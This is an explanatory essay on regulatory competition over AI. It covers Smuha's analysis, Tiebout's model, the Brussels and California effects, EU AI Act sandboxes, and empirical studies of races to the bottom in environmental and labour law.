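# Regulatory competition over AI: whether rival national regimes help or harm

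## Regulatory competition and Smuha's argument about AI

Regulatory competition occurs when governments adjust their rules to attract or keep firms, skilled workers and capital, or to get other governments to copy those rules. Economists and lawyers have argued about it for decades in fields such as company law, banking and environmental protection. Artificial intelligence is a newer case. The European Union, the United States, China and many smaller countries want AI developers and investment, and they are writing different rules for both. Some scholars expect this rivalry to improve the rules, because governments can try different approaches and copy whatever works. Others expect it to weaken them, because governments that fear losing business may protect their people less.

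In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) compared the release of 375 large language models in Europe and the United States. Figueiredo (2026) reported that 11 percent reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7 percent for the United Kingdom. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had the highest rate of any company, with about 26 percent of its releases late or missing in the EU and about 15 percent in the UK. Across all the companies, the main regulatory cause was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The researchers found no strong evidence that the newer AI Act had delayed any releases in the period they studied. Delays have also become rarer, and the researchers found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in either market in the first five months of 2026.

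Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. When Meta released its Muse Wonder model that October, it did not say whether it would publish the weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. Its decision affects how much documentation it must provide under EU law, because a genuinely free and open model is exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*.

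Regulatory competition occurs when one government sets its rules in response to what another has done or to where it expects firms to go. Two countries may also have different rules because their voters want different things, which is not competition. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) asked in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* whether regulatory competition could happen with AI, whether it was already happening, and whether it would be desirable.

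### Tiebout's towns

Smuha traces the idea of regulatory competition to Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Tiebout was answering fellow economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson, who had concluded that no market could determine how much a government should spend on public goods, because people have no reason to be honest about what they want. A citizen who wants good police protection does better to understate the wish, avoid the tax and enjoy the protection anyway. Tiebout accepted this argument for national governments but not for towns. A family leaving the city for the suburbs compares schools, beaches, roads and taxes, then picks the town that suits it best. The family reveals what it wants by moving, much as a shopper does by buying.

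The model rests on many assumptions. Residents know what every town offers and move freely to the one that fits their tastes. There are many towns to choose from, and nobody is tied to a job, because Tiebout has everyone live on dividends. Each town has an ideal size, set by something it cannot enlarge, such as its beach. It recruits residents when it is below that size and discourages them when it is above. To show why the cost of moving matters, Tiebout imagined lifeguards across the country winning higher wages. Taxes rise in every beach town, and residents who hardly care about the beach must decide whether the saving is worth a move inland. If enough of them go, the country buys fewer lifeguard services, but if moving costs too much, they stay and pay for something they do not much want.

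Tiebout also assumed that no town's services help or harm its neighbours. Economists call such an effect an externality, which here means a harm or benefit to people elsewhere from one place's rules or spending. Tiebout's examples were a town that sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease, which benefits the town next door, and a town whose poor law enforcement harms its neighbours. He thought some joining of authorities might be appropriate where these effects are large enough, and gave the state police and the FBI as examples.

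Each of Tiebout's towns keeps a fixed mix of taxes and services, and residents adjust by choosing where to live. Later writers added governments that experiment, watch one another and improve. *Regulatory Co-opetition* (Geradin and McCahery 2005) surveys their work. In this extended theory, which Smuha takes up, governments supply law as firms supply goods. Citizens and businesses are the customers, who can leave if the law's burdens outweigh its benefits to them, and a central body that sets one standard for everybody looks like a cartel.

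Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, rigorously proved Tiebout's original result, but only under assumptions so special that the public goods become essentially private ones. Under more general assumptions, a stable outcome may not exist, or may be wasteful. Extending the result to regulation adds another difficulty. Tiebout's movers are the same people who live with the town's services, whereas Geradin and McCahery observe that capital crosses borders much more easily than people do. Their example is American company law. Managers choose the state in which a company incorporates, so states that want the business have reason to write law that suits managers, whose interests often conflict with those of shareholders. AI has the same problem to a greater degree, because the developer may be able to move while most of the people whom the rules protect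 stay where they are.

### Whether the conditions hold for AI

Smuha places a country at the "top" when it offers appropriate protection from AI's harms and still secures its benefits, and at the "bottom" when the pursuit of AI has led its government to leave people exposed to the risks. Governments race to the top when they respond to one another by improving their rules, and to the bottom when they respond by loosening them. She concedes that neither end is objective, since a country's constitution and legal culture shape what it counts as appropriate.

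Smuha takes five conditions for a race to the top from the earlier literature: decentralised rule-making power, transparent information about how well each regime works, the ability to change course quickly, cheap relocation, and no significant externalities. She finds only the first clearly present, since states could write their own AI rules and no international body had bound them to any when she wrote.

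Information about AI regulation is available in theory but obscure in practice, because privacy, liability, tax, consumer and intellectual property law all apply to AI at once. It is difficult to work out their combined effect without a team of specialised lawyers, which large companies can afford but small ones often cannot. Governments looking for a model to copy face the same problem. Smuha mentions the policy observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, as a partial remedy. Her own analysis sets most of these fields aside and focuses on rules aimed directly at "trustworthy" AI, which an EU expert group had defined as lawful, ethical and robust. This focus misses effects like those in the GovAI findings, where a general privacy law caused most of the delay.

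A national government changes policy more slowly than a town, and the EU is slower still because it has to coordinate 27 member states. Speed also depends greatly on who makes the rule, since an agency can usually revise one faster than a parliament can. Smuha adds that faster is not always better, since one may prefer a slow democracy to a swift autocracy.

Smuha thinks relocation is expensive. Companies that build AI into physical products rely on factories, and those that sell software or services need huge amounts of energy to store and analyze data. Company law can also make it hard to move a firm's legal seat, and immigration law can make it hard to move staff abroad. Yet relocation may matter less here than in Tiebout's suburbs, because much AI law is extraterritorial, meaning that it binds foreign firms whenever their product or its effects reach the regulating country. Meta, though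 based in California, can avoid EU rules only by keeping a product out of Europe, and even that may not always be enough. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the AI Act.

Smuha is at first more hopeful about externalities. A country that leaves AI unregulated will feel much of the damage at home, so it has reason to protect its own citizens, which also protects foreigners. She names two exceptions. One is a system made only for export, whose harms fall entirely abroad. Her examples are AI for meddling in foreign elections, for cyberattacks and for war. The other exception is a state that does not regard the effect as a harm, for instance because it cares less about individual privacy than its neighbours do. She also worries that governments may overlook harms that are slow or hard to see,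 such as damage to the environment or culture.

The first exception is probably too narrow. A country can regulate too little even if it bears part of the harm itself, as long as it keeps most of the gain. Geradin and McCahery recall that Britain for many years did not control sulphur emissions from its power stations because the wind carried most of the damage to Scandinavia and elsewhere. The electricity itself was not exported. An AI service with customers in a hundred countries but its profits and payroll in one is more like those power stations than like a weapon made for use abroad.

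Smuha considers it "doubtful" that the basic conditions for regulatory competition are present. She adds that empirical evidence was lacking on how hard it is to switch regimes and how large the externalities are, so her conclusion is a reasoned guess. It weakens both the hope and the fear about regulatory competition, because if developers can hardly move, countries can't attract them by promising better governance or by cutting protection. Legislatures may still do damage if they believe that companies will leave. Geradin and McCahery think that many companies' threats to leave are empty, but they also report the argument that a mere threat can be enough to move a legislature.

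### Trust and the first mover

Smuha found that governments had not, so far, entered a race to the bottom. She argues that this is because they had begun to see trust as an economic asset, since people will not adopt a technology they distrust. Companies such as Microsoft and IBM had also called for binding rules. She supports the point with a survey by the Capgemini Research Institute, part of the consulting firm Capgemini, which found that consumers are more loyal to companies with ethical AI and willing to spend more on them. This is thin evidence, because what people say they would pay is a poor guide to what they do pay, and a consultancy that advises companies on technology has an interest in the answer. Smuha also cites critics. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation wrote that consumers do not want to buy an "ethical" smart toaster, and others held that the GDPR was putting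 Europe further behind the United States and China.

Her more original argument is that regulating first can give a country an advantage. Suppose country A adopts new requirements for AI systems. Its own companies must learn to meet them, and so must companies in country B that want to sell in A. These exporters now bear a cost that B's purely domestic companies avoid. To remove this disadvantage at home, they lobby B's government to impose similar requirements on everyone. By the time B does, A's companies have already absorbed the cost, while B's domestic companies are only starting to, and B ends up following rules that A set.

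Smuha had the GDPR in mind, which many countries outside Europe had imitated. Her argument is closely related to what scholars call the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad. She notes that it depends on a large consumer market open to foreign trade. It also seems to require that exporters have more political weight than domestic companies that oppose stricter rules. The exporters would also have to prefer a stricter law at home to alternatives such as making a separate version for A, staying out of A, or pressing A to relax its rules. Smuha does not examine these choices. Lancieri's later *AI regulation* focuses on the strategic behaviour of countries and companies.

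The first-mover argument also describes a different kind of competition from Tiebout's. In Tiebout's model, towns compete for residents and lose them if they serve them badly. Country A competes for influence, which depends on the size of its market rather than the quality of its rule, so a clumsy first rule could spread as well as a good one.

Smuha distinguishes regulatory competition, in which a state tries to offer the more attractive regime, from what she calls "competition by regulation", in which it uses its rules to hurt a rival's economy or shield its own. For instance, a state may impose domestic procurement obligations, block international data transfers or ban dealings with a foreign company, as the United States did with the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

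### Convergence in 2019 and 2020

Smuha also saw countries' approaches to AI converging, even as they competed for the lead. Japan, Canada, China, Dubai, Singapore and Australia had all produced ethics guidelines or drafts of them. In May 2019 the OECD's members and six partner countries adopted common principles for AI. These drew heavily on the EU expert group's idea of trustworthiness, and the European Commission had sat on the OECD's drafting group. A month later the G20, whose members include the United States, China and Russia, endorsed principles that drew on the OECD's. In September the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, set up a committee to examine a legal framework for AI. Apart from the EU, the Council was the first multilateral body to say it would consider binding rules.

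Rival powers also competed within international standards bodies. Each wanted its own standard adopted worldwide because its companies had already adapted to it. When ISO and IEC created a subcommittee for AI, China and the United States fought over its leadership.

As Smuha says in her conclusion, nearly all of this was voluntary, and the guidelines gave nobody anything to enforce once harm had occurred. Governments that disagree deeply can still sign principles that don't bind them, so their agreement in 2019 is weak evidence of what they would do when rules became binding. Smuha finished the paper before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and knew only that a proposal was due in early 2021. In a 2023 essay for Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, she wrote that soft law had mainly driven the race she had described, and that the stakes had changed significantly since then.

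### Whether convergence is desirable

Smuha finds common rules attractive because they give people some basic safeguards wherever they live and assure each government that the others will not drop protection for profit. In game theory terms, they can hold states in an equilibrium, a position that none of them gains by leaving. She asks how much protection that equilibrium would provide and how long it would last. States with different values may agree only on what the least protective of them can accept. This could lower protection overall, so she wants any agreement to leave countries free to adopt stronger protections at home. Binding rules with sanctions would be more stable than voluntary guidelines, although states may breach even binding rules in areas where they guard their sovereignty most closely, such as military matters.

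Even if the common rules were both protective and stable, Smuha argues against adopting them early. Nobody yet understood the effects of AI, or of regulating it, well, and a mistake in a worldwide rule would apply everywhere. A mediocre rule would also be hard to recognise, because no country would be running a rival model with better results. She acknowledges that experiments can do harm, and that a municipality that picks the wrong tax rate does less of it than a country that lets AI systems misdiagnose patients or discriminate against loan applicants. The argument is therefore strongest where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed.

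Her other reason is that countries differ. Poorer economies may depend more on jobs that are easy to automate, and research she cites suggests that low- and middle-income countries are more vulnerable to AI's social harms. Rules designed for rich countries could suit these countries badly.

Smuha therefore settles on "regulatory co-opetition", meaning common rules on some matters and national competition on others. She takes the term from a 2000 article by Daniel Esty and Damien Geradin. Their theory, as Geradin and McCahery present it, also covers rivalry and cooperation between levels of government, between departments of the same government, and between governments and outside groups such as charities and industry associations. Smuha mainly uses the part about states. She wants countries to cooperate and harmonise, or agree on common rules, where a lack of rules would harm people across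 borders. Elsewhere, countries can compete with less danger. A shared base might even help them compete, because it makes their regimes easier to compare.

Scholars of regulatory competition had nearly settled on this view. Esty (2000), in *Regulatory Competition in Focus*, reported a strong consensus for common rules where spillovers cross borders, and growing agreement that the benefits of competition are "highly context specific". This test is difficult to apply to AI because it requires knowing which harms cross borders and how large they are, and Smuha had found that evidence missing.

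## The case that competing regimes help

People who favour competing regimes reply that governments must try different rules to get the evidence Smuha found missing. Many of them also hope that strict rules in a large market will raise standards elsewhere. These two positions partly conflict, because if one rule spreads everywhere, governments will no longer have different rules to learn from.

In *Competition in AI Regulation*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Howell (2024) argues that nobody knows the best rules for a new industry, and that rival regimes help reveal them much as rival products reveal what customers want. The worst outcome, in her view, would be quick convergence on one global rulebook, which she thinks the EU's AI Act might bring about. Her evidence comes from broadband, where she says strict European rules led to less and later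 investment than in the United States. But Europe and the United States differ in many ways besides their broadband rules, and investment is only one measure of how well those rules work.

### Learning from different rules

The policy scholars Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger argue in *On the Shoulders of Others* that harmonisation is right once governments know what they want from a rule and how to get it. Harmonising earlier risks locking them into inefficient means, the wrong goal or both. The two scholars recall in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) that, in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried about passengers running out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers. They also reject waiting for certainty, because inaction shapes society too.

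Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, makes a related case using Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of "experimentalist governance". Under this approach, independent governments share broad goals, choose their own means, watch one another's results and copy selectively. Crum presents this as an alternative to rivalry, so his argument supports having different rules more than it supports competing for firms. Governments can learn from each other without that competition.

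American states offer a current example. In an essay that the Dhaka Courier reprinted in 2025, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang counted 210 bills on private-sector AI in 42 states and described the states as laboratories. Illinois has banned AI therapy without a licensed professional, while Utah allows mental-health chatbots with disclosures and safeguards. Researchers could compare how patients fare in the two states.

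An invented example shows what variety might be worth. Rules A and B are equally likely to be the better one. Over ten years, the better rule is worth 10 a year to each country and the worse one 4. If all countries adopt the same rule and never learn which is better, each expects 7 a year, or 70 in total. If instead half adopt A and half adopt B, and after two years everyone sees the results and uses the better rule, each expects 2 × 7 + 8 × 10 = 94. Each further year of delay before the switch lowers this total by 3.

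Suppose that if any country uses the wrong rule, every country suffers a one-off loss of D. If countries split between the rules, some will use the wrong one, so the loss is certain and each country expects 94 − D. If they all adopt the same guess, the loss occurs half the time, and each expects 70 − D/2. Splitting is better only if D is below 48. A biased hiring tool in one country is unlikely to do that much harm to the others, but a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks might.

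The example also favours variety by assuming that countries with a common rule never learn. If they could recognise a benefit of 4 as a sign of failure and switch together after two years, they too would expect 94 before any loss, and they would risk D only half the time. Variety is therefore most valuable when a government can't judge its own rule without seeing a rival in use. Smuha thought this was true of AI and gave it as one reason against early convergence, along with countries' differing needs.

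### Why governments may experiment too little

The image of states as laboratories comes from the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that one state could experiment without risk to the rest of the country. In the example above, D would then be zero. Even then, governments may run too few experiments. Rose-Ackerman (1980) argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* that politicians who want to be re-elected have reason to avoid risky policies. Writers on federalism also credit her with the argument that governments hold back because others can copy their successes for free.

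Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, modelled this free-riding problem. Two regions each choose between a familiar policy, with a known payoff of zero, and an experimental one whose payoff is uncertain. They choose again in a second period, after seeing the results. A region experiments if the payoff it expects now, plus the second-period gain it expects from experimenting rather than waiting, weighted by how much it values the future, is above zero. A neighbour's experiment raises the payoff a region expects from waiting, because the region can learn by watching, and so usually weakens its reason to experiment itself.

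Strumpf compared this with a central government that must use one policy everywhere. The central government experiments more when a policy is likely to work similarly in both regions, and adding regions strengthens its advantage. Separate governments can do better when there are several new policies to try, since each learns most by testing one that its neighbours are not.

For AI, this suggests that free-riding will be worst for rules on testing the most advanced models, because the same models are sold in many countries and one government's findings would be useful to the rest. Rules for AI in courts or hospitals depend more on local institutions, so governments have more reason to run their own trials. Governments also have motives that Strumpf's basic model leaves out, such as the first-mover advantage Smuha described, but a law written to gain influence may be a poor experiment.

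Copying a law also does not prove that a government has learned anything. Strumpf recalls that ten states copied a 1931 California trade law word for word, including two serious typographical errors. Learning requires someone to measure the outcome and a government to be willing to change course. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that political agreement is hard to reach and that rules tend to survive even when new evidence counts against them.

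### Regulatory sandboxes

The EU tried to build learning into the AI Act through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them. The British financial regulator opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016, borrowing the idea from clinical trials. The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one for AI, alone or with other states. Participation is voluntary, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) explains that the core services must be free for start-ups and small firms.

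The Council of the EU announced in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the deadline would move from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The same reform creates an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies, according to the trade association ACT in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026).

Spain was the first EU member state to pilot an AI regulatory sandbox. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, reports that Spain chose 12 projects from 44 applications and began testing in April 2025. The projects included a credit-risk tool, a facial recognition system and software for checking job applications. Spain planned to publish technical guides and a report on best practice, which would let other countries learn from its work. As of June 2025, 16 of the 27 member states had not published detailed plans for their sandboxes.

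Ahern found little research on whether sandboxes work. Financial sandboxes are associated with higher venture investment, but policymakers report mixed results on whether they increase competition. Investment is also weak evidence of how well sandboxes protect customers. The economist Raghuram Rajan adds in *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation* (2025) that a small trial can miss the discoveries that come when unexpected users try a product.

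An AI Act sandbox also tests something narrower than which of two rules works better. The Act's requirements probably still apply inside it, in Ahern's reading, and other laws certainly do. Participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith avoid the Act's fines but remain liable for harm to others. They receive a report on the tests, which may speed up approval but does not certify compliance. Regulators can learn from this how to apply the Act, but much less about whether a different law would work better. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) defends this kind of learning on the grounds that some legal uncertainty gives regulators and developers room to work out what abstract requirements mean in practice.

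If 27 countries work it out separately, however, they may reach different answers. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the freedom of national authorities over their sandboxes part of "a major coordination problem". Ahern expects some developers to shop for the most lenient authority, a form of regulatory arbitrage in which a company could test under an accommodating regulator and then sell across the EU. The Act is meant to give participation the same legal effects in every member state, which makes a lenient host more valuable. Ahern still thinks competition between sandboxes can be healthy if it is over speed and helpfulness. An outsider may struggle to tell a quick regulator from a careless one, so she suggests making the final reports available centrally to help authorities compare.

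### How strict rules might spread

The political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). American law let California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country. Carmakers built cars that met those limits so they could sell in the state's large market, and other states and the federal government later tightened their own limits. As in Smuha's first-mover argument, companies that already meet a strict standard have reason to want other governments to adopt it.

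Zhang expects this to happen with American AI law, as companies adopt the strictest workable standard rather than follow 50 different ones. She also says that competition for investment keeps states from regulating too strictly. Her example is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill imposing heavy duties on developers of the most advanced models, and the state later adopted a narrower transparency law. Zhang sees this as useful moderation, though someone who supported the original bill would see a state giving up protection to keep its companies.

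Anu Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect extends Vogel's idea to the EU. In the de facto version, companies apply EU rules worldwide, and in the de jure version, other governments enact similar laws. Bradford gives five conditions for the effect: a large market, the capacity to regulate it, strict standards, inelastic targets (what is regulated can't easily move elsewhere) and non-divisibility (companies find it impractical to follow different standards in different markets).

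The EU meets the first condition fairly well. It has about 450 million people, and developers release most language models there without delay. Its regulatory capacity is mixed. The Commission can now enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, though Crum expects fines only after a long exchange with the company. National authorities supervise most "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and the slow start on sandboxes suggests that many of these authorities are not ready.

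The Act is strict in places, banning some uses outright and requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. But Crum finds that most of it sets procedures, under which companies largely assess their own high-risk systems and standards bodies supply the details. He doubts that other governments can easily copy this. The high-risk rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can observe their results yet.

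A target is inelastic if it cannot easily escape the regulator. Since the AI Act is extraterritorial, a developer's main way to escape it is to stay out of the European market. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Staying out means giving up European revenue, so the threat is more credible from a company that earns little there.

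The most doubtful condition is non-divisibility, which holds when making a separate version for Europe costs more than applying EU rules everywhere. Crum considers AI applications "far from non-divisible". Companies already adapt phone apps to different countries, and makers of cars or medical devices can do the same with the AI inside them. AI applications also lack the network effects that make it hard to split a social media platform into regional versions.

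Crum's point is strongest for rules about the finished product. A developer can show a warning label or switch off a feature for European users at little cost. Rules about how a developer trains a model are harder to confine to Europe, because training a second large model is expensive. If the EU required different training data, for example, a developer might use them for every customer. But it might also release the model outside Europe first, as some companies already do, and delaying the European release is an inexpensive way to divide the market. A Brussels effect is therefore more likely for rules about training and testing than for rules about labels and features, provided Europe is too valuable to skip.

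Rajan suggests how strict rules could help even if companies make separate versions. American developers grow quickly under light rules, then meet stricter ones in Europe and have strong reasons to find cheap ways to comply. Those methods may then make products safer in the United States too. Rajan calls this the ideal scenario but warns that American companies could cause harm worldwide before European regulators catch up. Companies don't have to use the safer methods at home, so his argument is strongest where safety also helps sell the product or costs almost nothing.

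### The economists' defence of competition

Economists also defend competition on grounds that don't depend on learning or imitation. In *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab modelled many small communities that compete for capital by setting taxes and pollution limits. A looser limit attracts capital and raises wages, but the people who earn those wages also breathe the dirtier air. Residents therefore loosen the limit only until the extra income is no longer worth the extra pollution. Because pollution in their model stays within the community, a planner who cared about everyone would choose the same limit.

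The result holds only if residents share the same interests, their government does what they want, and no community is large enough to affect the return on capital. Pollution must not cross borders, and governments must be able to pay for services without taxing capital. Oates and Schwab showed that a government that taxes capital will set its pollution limits too loosely, because each new factory brings in tax revenue.

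In *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992), the legal scholar Richard Revesz used an economic model of competition between states to challenge the case for federal environmental standards. He accepted federal rules for pollution that crosses state lines, but not rules meant to stop states from competing for industry. A state that cannot attract factories with looser pollution limits can still offer lower taxes or weaker safety rules for workers. Similarly, countries that agreed on how to test AI models could still compete through subsidies, cheap electricity or looser privacy law.

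Oates and Schwab's assumptions fit AI developers badly. A few large powers dominate the competition, and a developer's products may harm people who live far from its staff and shareholders and have no vote where the company is based. The model fits better when a city decides how its own police or schools may use AI, because most of the benefits and harms then fall on people who can vote on the decision.

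## The case that competing regimes harm

Critics of competing regimes make three complaints that people often merge: governments weaken their safety rules to keep up with rivals, companies exploit the gaps between regimes, and conflicting rules waste effort. The third complaint often comes from people who want fewer rules. A single lax global rule would satisfy them, but it would give everyone the weak protection that other critics fear.

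### When loosening pays

An invented example shows when a government gains by weakening its rules. Two countries start with strict AI rules, and each scores 0. If only one country loosens its rules, it wins business worth 3 from the other. If both do, no business moves. Each lax regime also causes harm of 10, with a share s falling at home and the rest on the other country. The table gives one country's score.

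| Share of harm at home | Its choice | Other country strict | Other country lax |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.2 | Stay strict | 0 | −11 |
| s = 0.2 | Loosen | +1 | −10 |
| s = 0.6 | Stay strict | 0 | −7 |
| s = 0.6 | Loosen | −3 | −10 |

With s = 0.2, a country that loosens alone gains 3 in business and suffers 2 in harm. If the other country has already loosened, a country that stays strict loses 3 in business and suffers 8 in harm from abroad, for a total of −11, while loosening too would leave it at −10. Loosening is therefore the better choice whatever the other country does, and both end at −10, although both would be at 0 if they had stayed strict. With s = 0.6, the harm at home is 6, which exceeds the 3 gained in business, so staying strict is better whatever the other country does. The better choice changes at s = 0.3.

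AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI help with making biological weapons resemble the case with s = 0.2, because the victims may live anywhere. A biased hiring tool or a faulty police facial recognition system is closer to s = 0.6 if the country that sets the rules also uses the system. If a company exports the same hiring tool to fifty countries, most of the harm again falls abroad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on AI and cybersecurity as robust, so the cross-border harms are not all speculative.

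Governments act on their own estimates, which can be wrong. With s = 0.6, a government will loosen its rules if it overlooks more than half of the harm, or if it thinks 7 of business is at stake when the true figure is 3. Companies can encourage both mistakes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one respondent wrote that race dynamics contribute directly to lobbying for deregulation.

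The temptation also shrinks when little business is at stake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that rivals share some safety research for this reason, and compares this to how Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety.

### Environmental and labour standards

Researchers have looked for races to the bottom in older fields of law for decades. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed work on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking. They argue that a race occurs only if companies move across borders because of differences in regulation and governments set their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions hold only rarely. Where rules became more alike, governments had more often harmonised them deliberately or imitated one another than competed.

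Holzinger and Sommerer, in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, tracked 17 environmental standards in 24 countries, most of them European, from 1970 to 2005. Governments changed these standards 918 times, 865 of them upward. Of the 53 downward changes, 16 reflected only a new way of measuring car emissions. In a companion study, they found that economic competition had no impact, while international harmonisation had a clear one.

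This is strong evidence against a general collapse of standards, but it does not rule out a milder problem. Any new standard is counted as an improvement, however weak. Standards can also rise more slowly than they would have without competition, which scholars call regulatory chill. And many of these countries could agree on common rules through the EU, whereas the United States and China have no such body for AI.

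A government can also keep a strict law but enforce it less. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how American states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste law from 1985 to 2000. In a race to the bottom, a state would follow rivals that enforce less but not those that enforce more. Konisky found that states responded to one another, but not in this pattern. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, later studied 35 years of mining and air pollution enforcement and did find it. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, concluded that economic competition between states had helped spread state laws that forbid environmental agencies to go beyond the federal minimum.

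Findings on labour standards are also mixed. *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) found, using data on 135 countries over 17 years, that countries tended to lower their labour standards in response to cuts elsewhere. The effect was stronger for enforcement than for written law, and strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, objected that earlier studies had not separated the effect of rivals' cuts from the effect of their improvements. They looked only at countries whose export competitors had, on balance, let union rights deteriorate, and gave more weight to competitors that sold similar products in large volumes. They found no evidence of a race to the bottom or of regulatory chill in either of their two samples, one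 of 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and the other of 144 from 1994 to 2010. But they tested competition for export markets, so their findings and those of Davies and Vadlamannati could both be right. Davies and Vadlamannati were concerned with competition for investment, which includes competition to attract AI developers.

How far these results apply to AI depends partly on what a rule covers. Holzinger and Sommerer distinguish standards for products from standards for production processes. If a government can apply a product standard to imports, making it strict does not disadvantage its own companies in the home market. Much of the EU's AI Act works this way because it also covers foreign companies that offer AI in the EU. A rule that binds only developers based in a country, such as a limit on how they train models or use them internally, is more like a process standard, which governments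 have more reason to weaken.

The cost of complying with rules also affects whether countries weaken them to compete. Holzinger and Sommerer cite Vogel's argument that, in all but a few industries, environmental rules cost too little to force rich countries to choose between clean air and competitiveness. Nobody has measured whether this holds for AI over a comparable period. Many governments also treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, so they may loosen a rule even when it costs companies little. The American enforcement studies suggest that a race may first appear as smaller enforcement budgets and fewer investigations, with no change in the law.

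### How companies use the gaps

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government starts by regulating conduct on its own territory, where its rules are easiest to enforce. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity to a more lenient country while still serving the same customers. The government can tolerate the evasion or extend its rule to conduct abroad.

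Evasion is difficult for a carmaker, because customs officers can stop its cars at the port. It is much easier for a digital service, which costs little to copy and reaches customers over the internet. Lancieri and his co-authors give the example of Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it successfully defended the copying as fair use. Copyright law is territorial, so the scanning did not make Google liable in the EU, even though Europeans could use the service.

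Training an AI model resembles scanning the books. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unsettled whether that law covers training outside the EU. If it does not, a developer could train a model under lighter copyright rules and then sell it to Europeans, and a company that already trains in the United States would not have to move to do so.

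Still, Lancieri and his co-authors consider evasion "relatively rare", even among digital companies, partly because they think companies know that governments can respond. For example, the United States and the EU extended their competition laws to cover foreign cartels that raise prices at home. In 2018, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which lets American investigators with a warrant obtain data from American companies wherever it is stored. The article includes no count of how often companies evade rules, so "relatively rare" is an informed impression.

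Competition between governments makes evasion more attractive, because a company can share its gains with the country that hosts it. Lancieri and his co-authors point to Ireland, where technology companies brought well-paid jobs and exports. These benefits encouraged Ireland to keep taxes low and regulation light while other EU countries bore the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched Ireland's incentives.

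The game has four possible global outcomes, depending on how much governments disagree and how much companies lose by making different versions of a product.

| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Adapting a product is cheap and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Differences are costly and governments can compromise | Competition policy |
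| One regime spreads (the Brussels effect) | Companies adopt the strictest rule everywhere and other governments don't object | Apple's use of USB-C chargers |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Rules on online content |

The article predicts that AI regulation will fragment, with allies occasionally cooperating, because governments think too much is at stake to accept a rival's rules. Lancieri and colleagues add that the greatest danger may be a form of harmonisation in which companies persuade governments everywhere to adopt the light rules companies prefer.

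### The cost of conflicting rules

Conflicting rules cost companies money even if nobody evades them. A company must find out what each country requires, adapt its product, and perhaps give up the savings from selling one version everywhere. Lancieri and his co-authors assume that this makes products worse or more expensive, though they note that a country may still gain more from its own rule than it loses.

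Some governments want rules that burden foreigners. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) describes countries that exclude foreign companies from computing subsidies, require local content or restrict exports of advanced chips. Most countries have not adopted such policies, and those that have tend to be rich and already strong in AI. Aaronson finds that the benefits go mainly to countries with the largest and most established technology firms. Poorer countries cannot match the spending and may find it harder to build systems that suit their own people.

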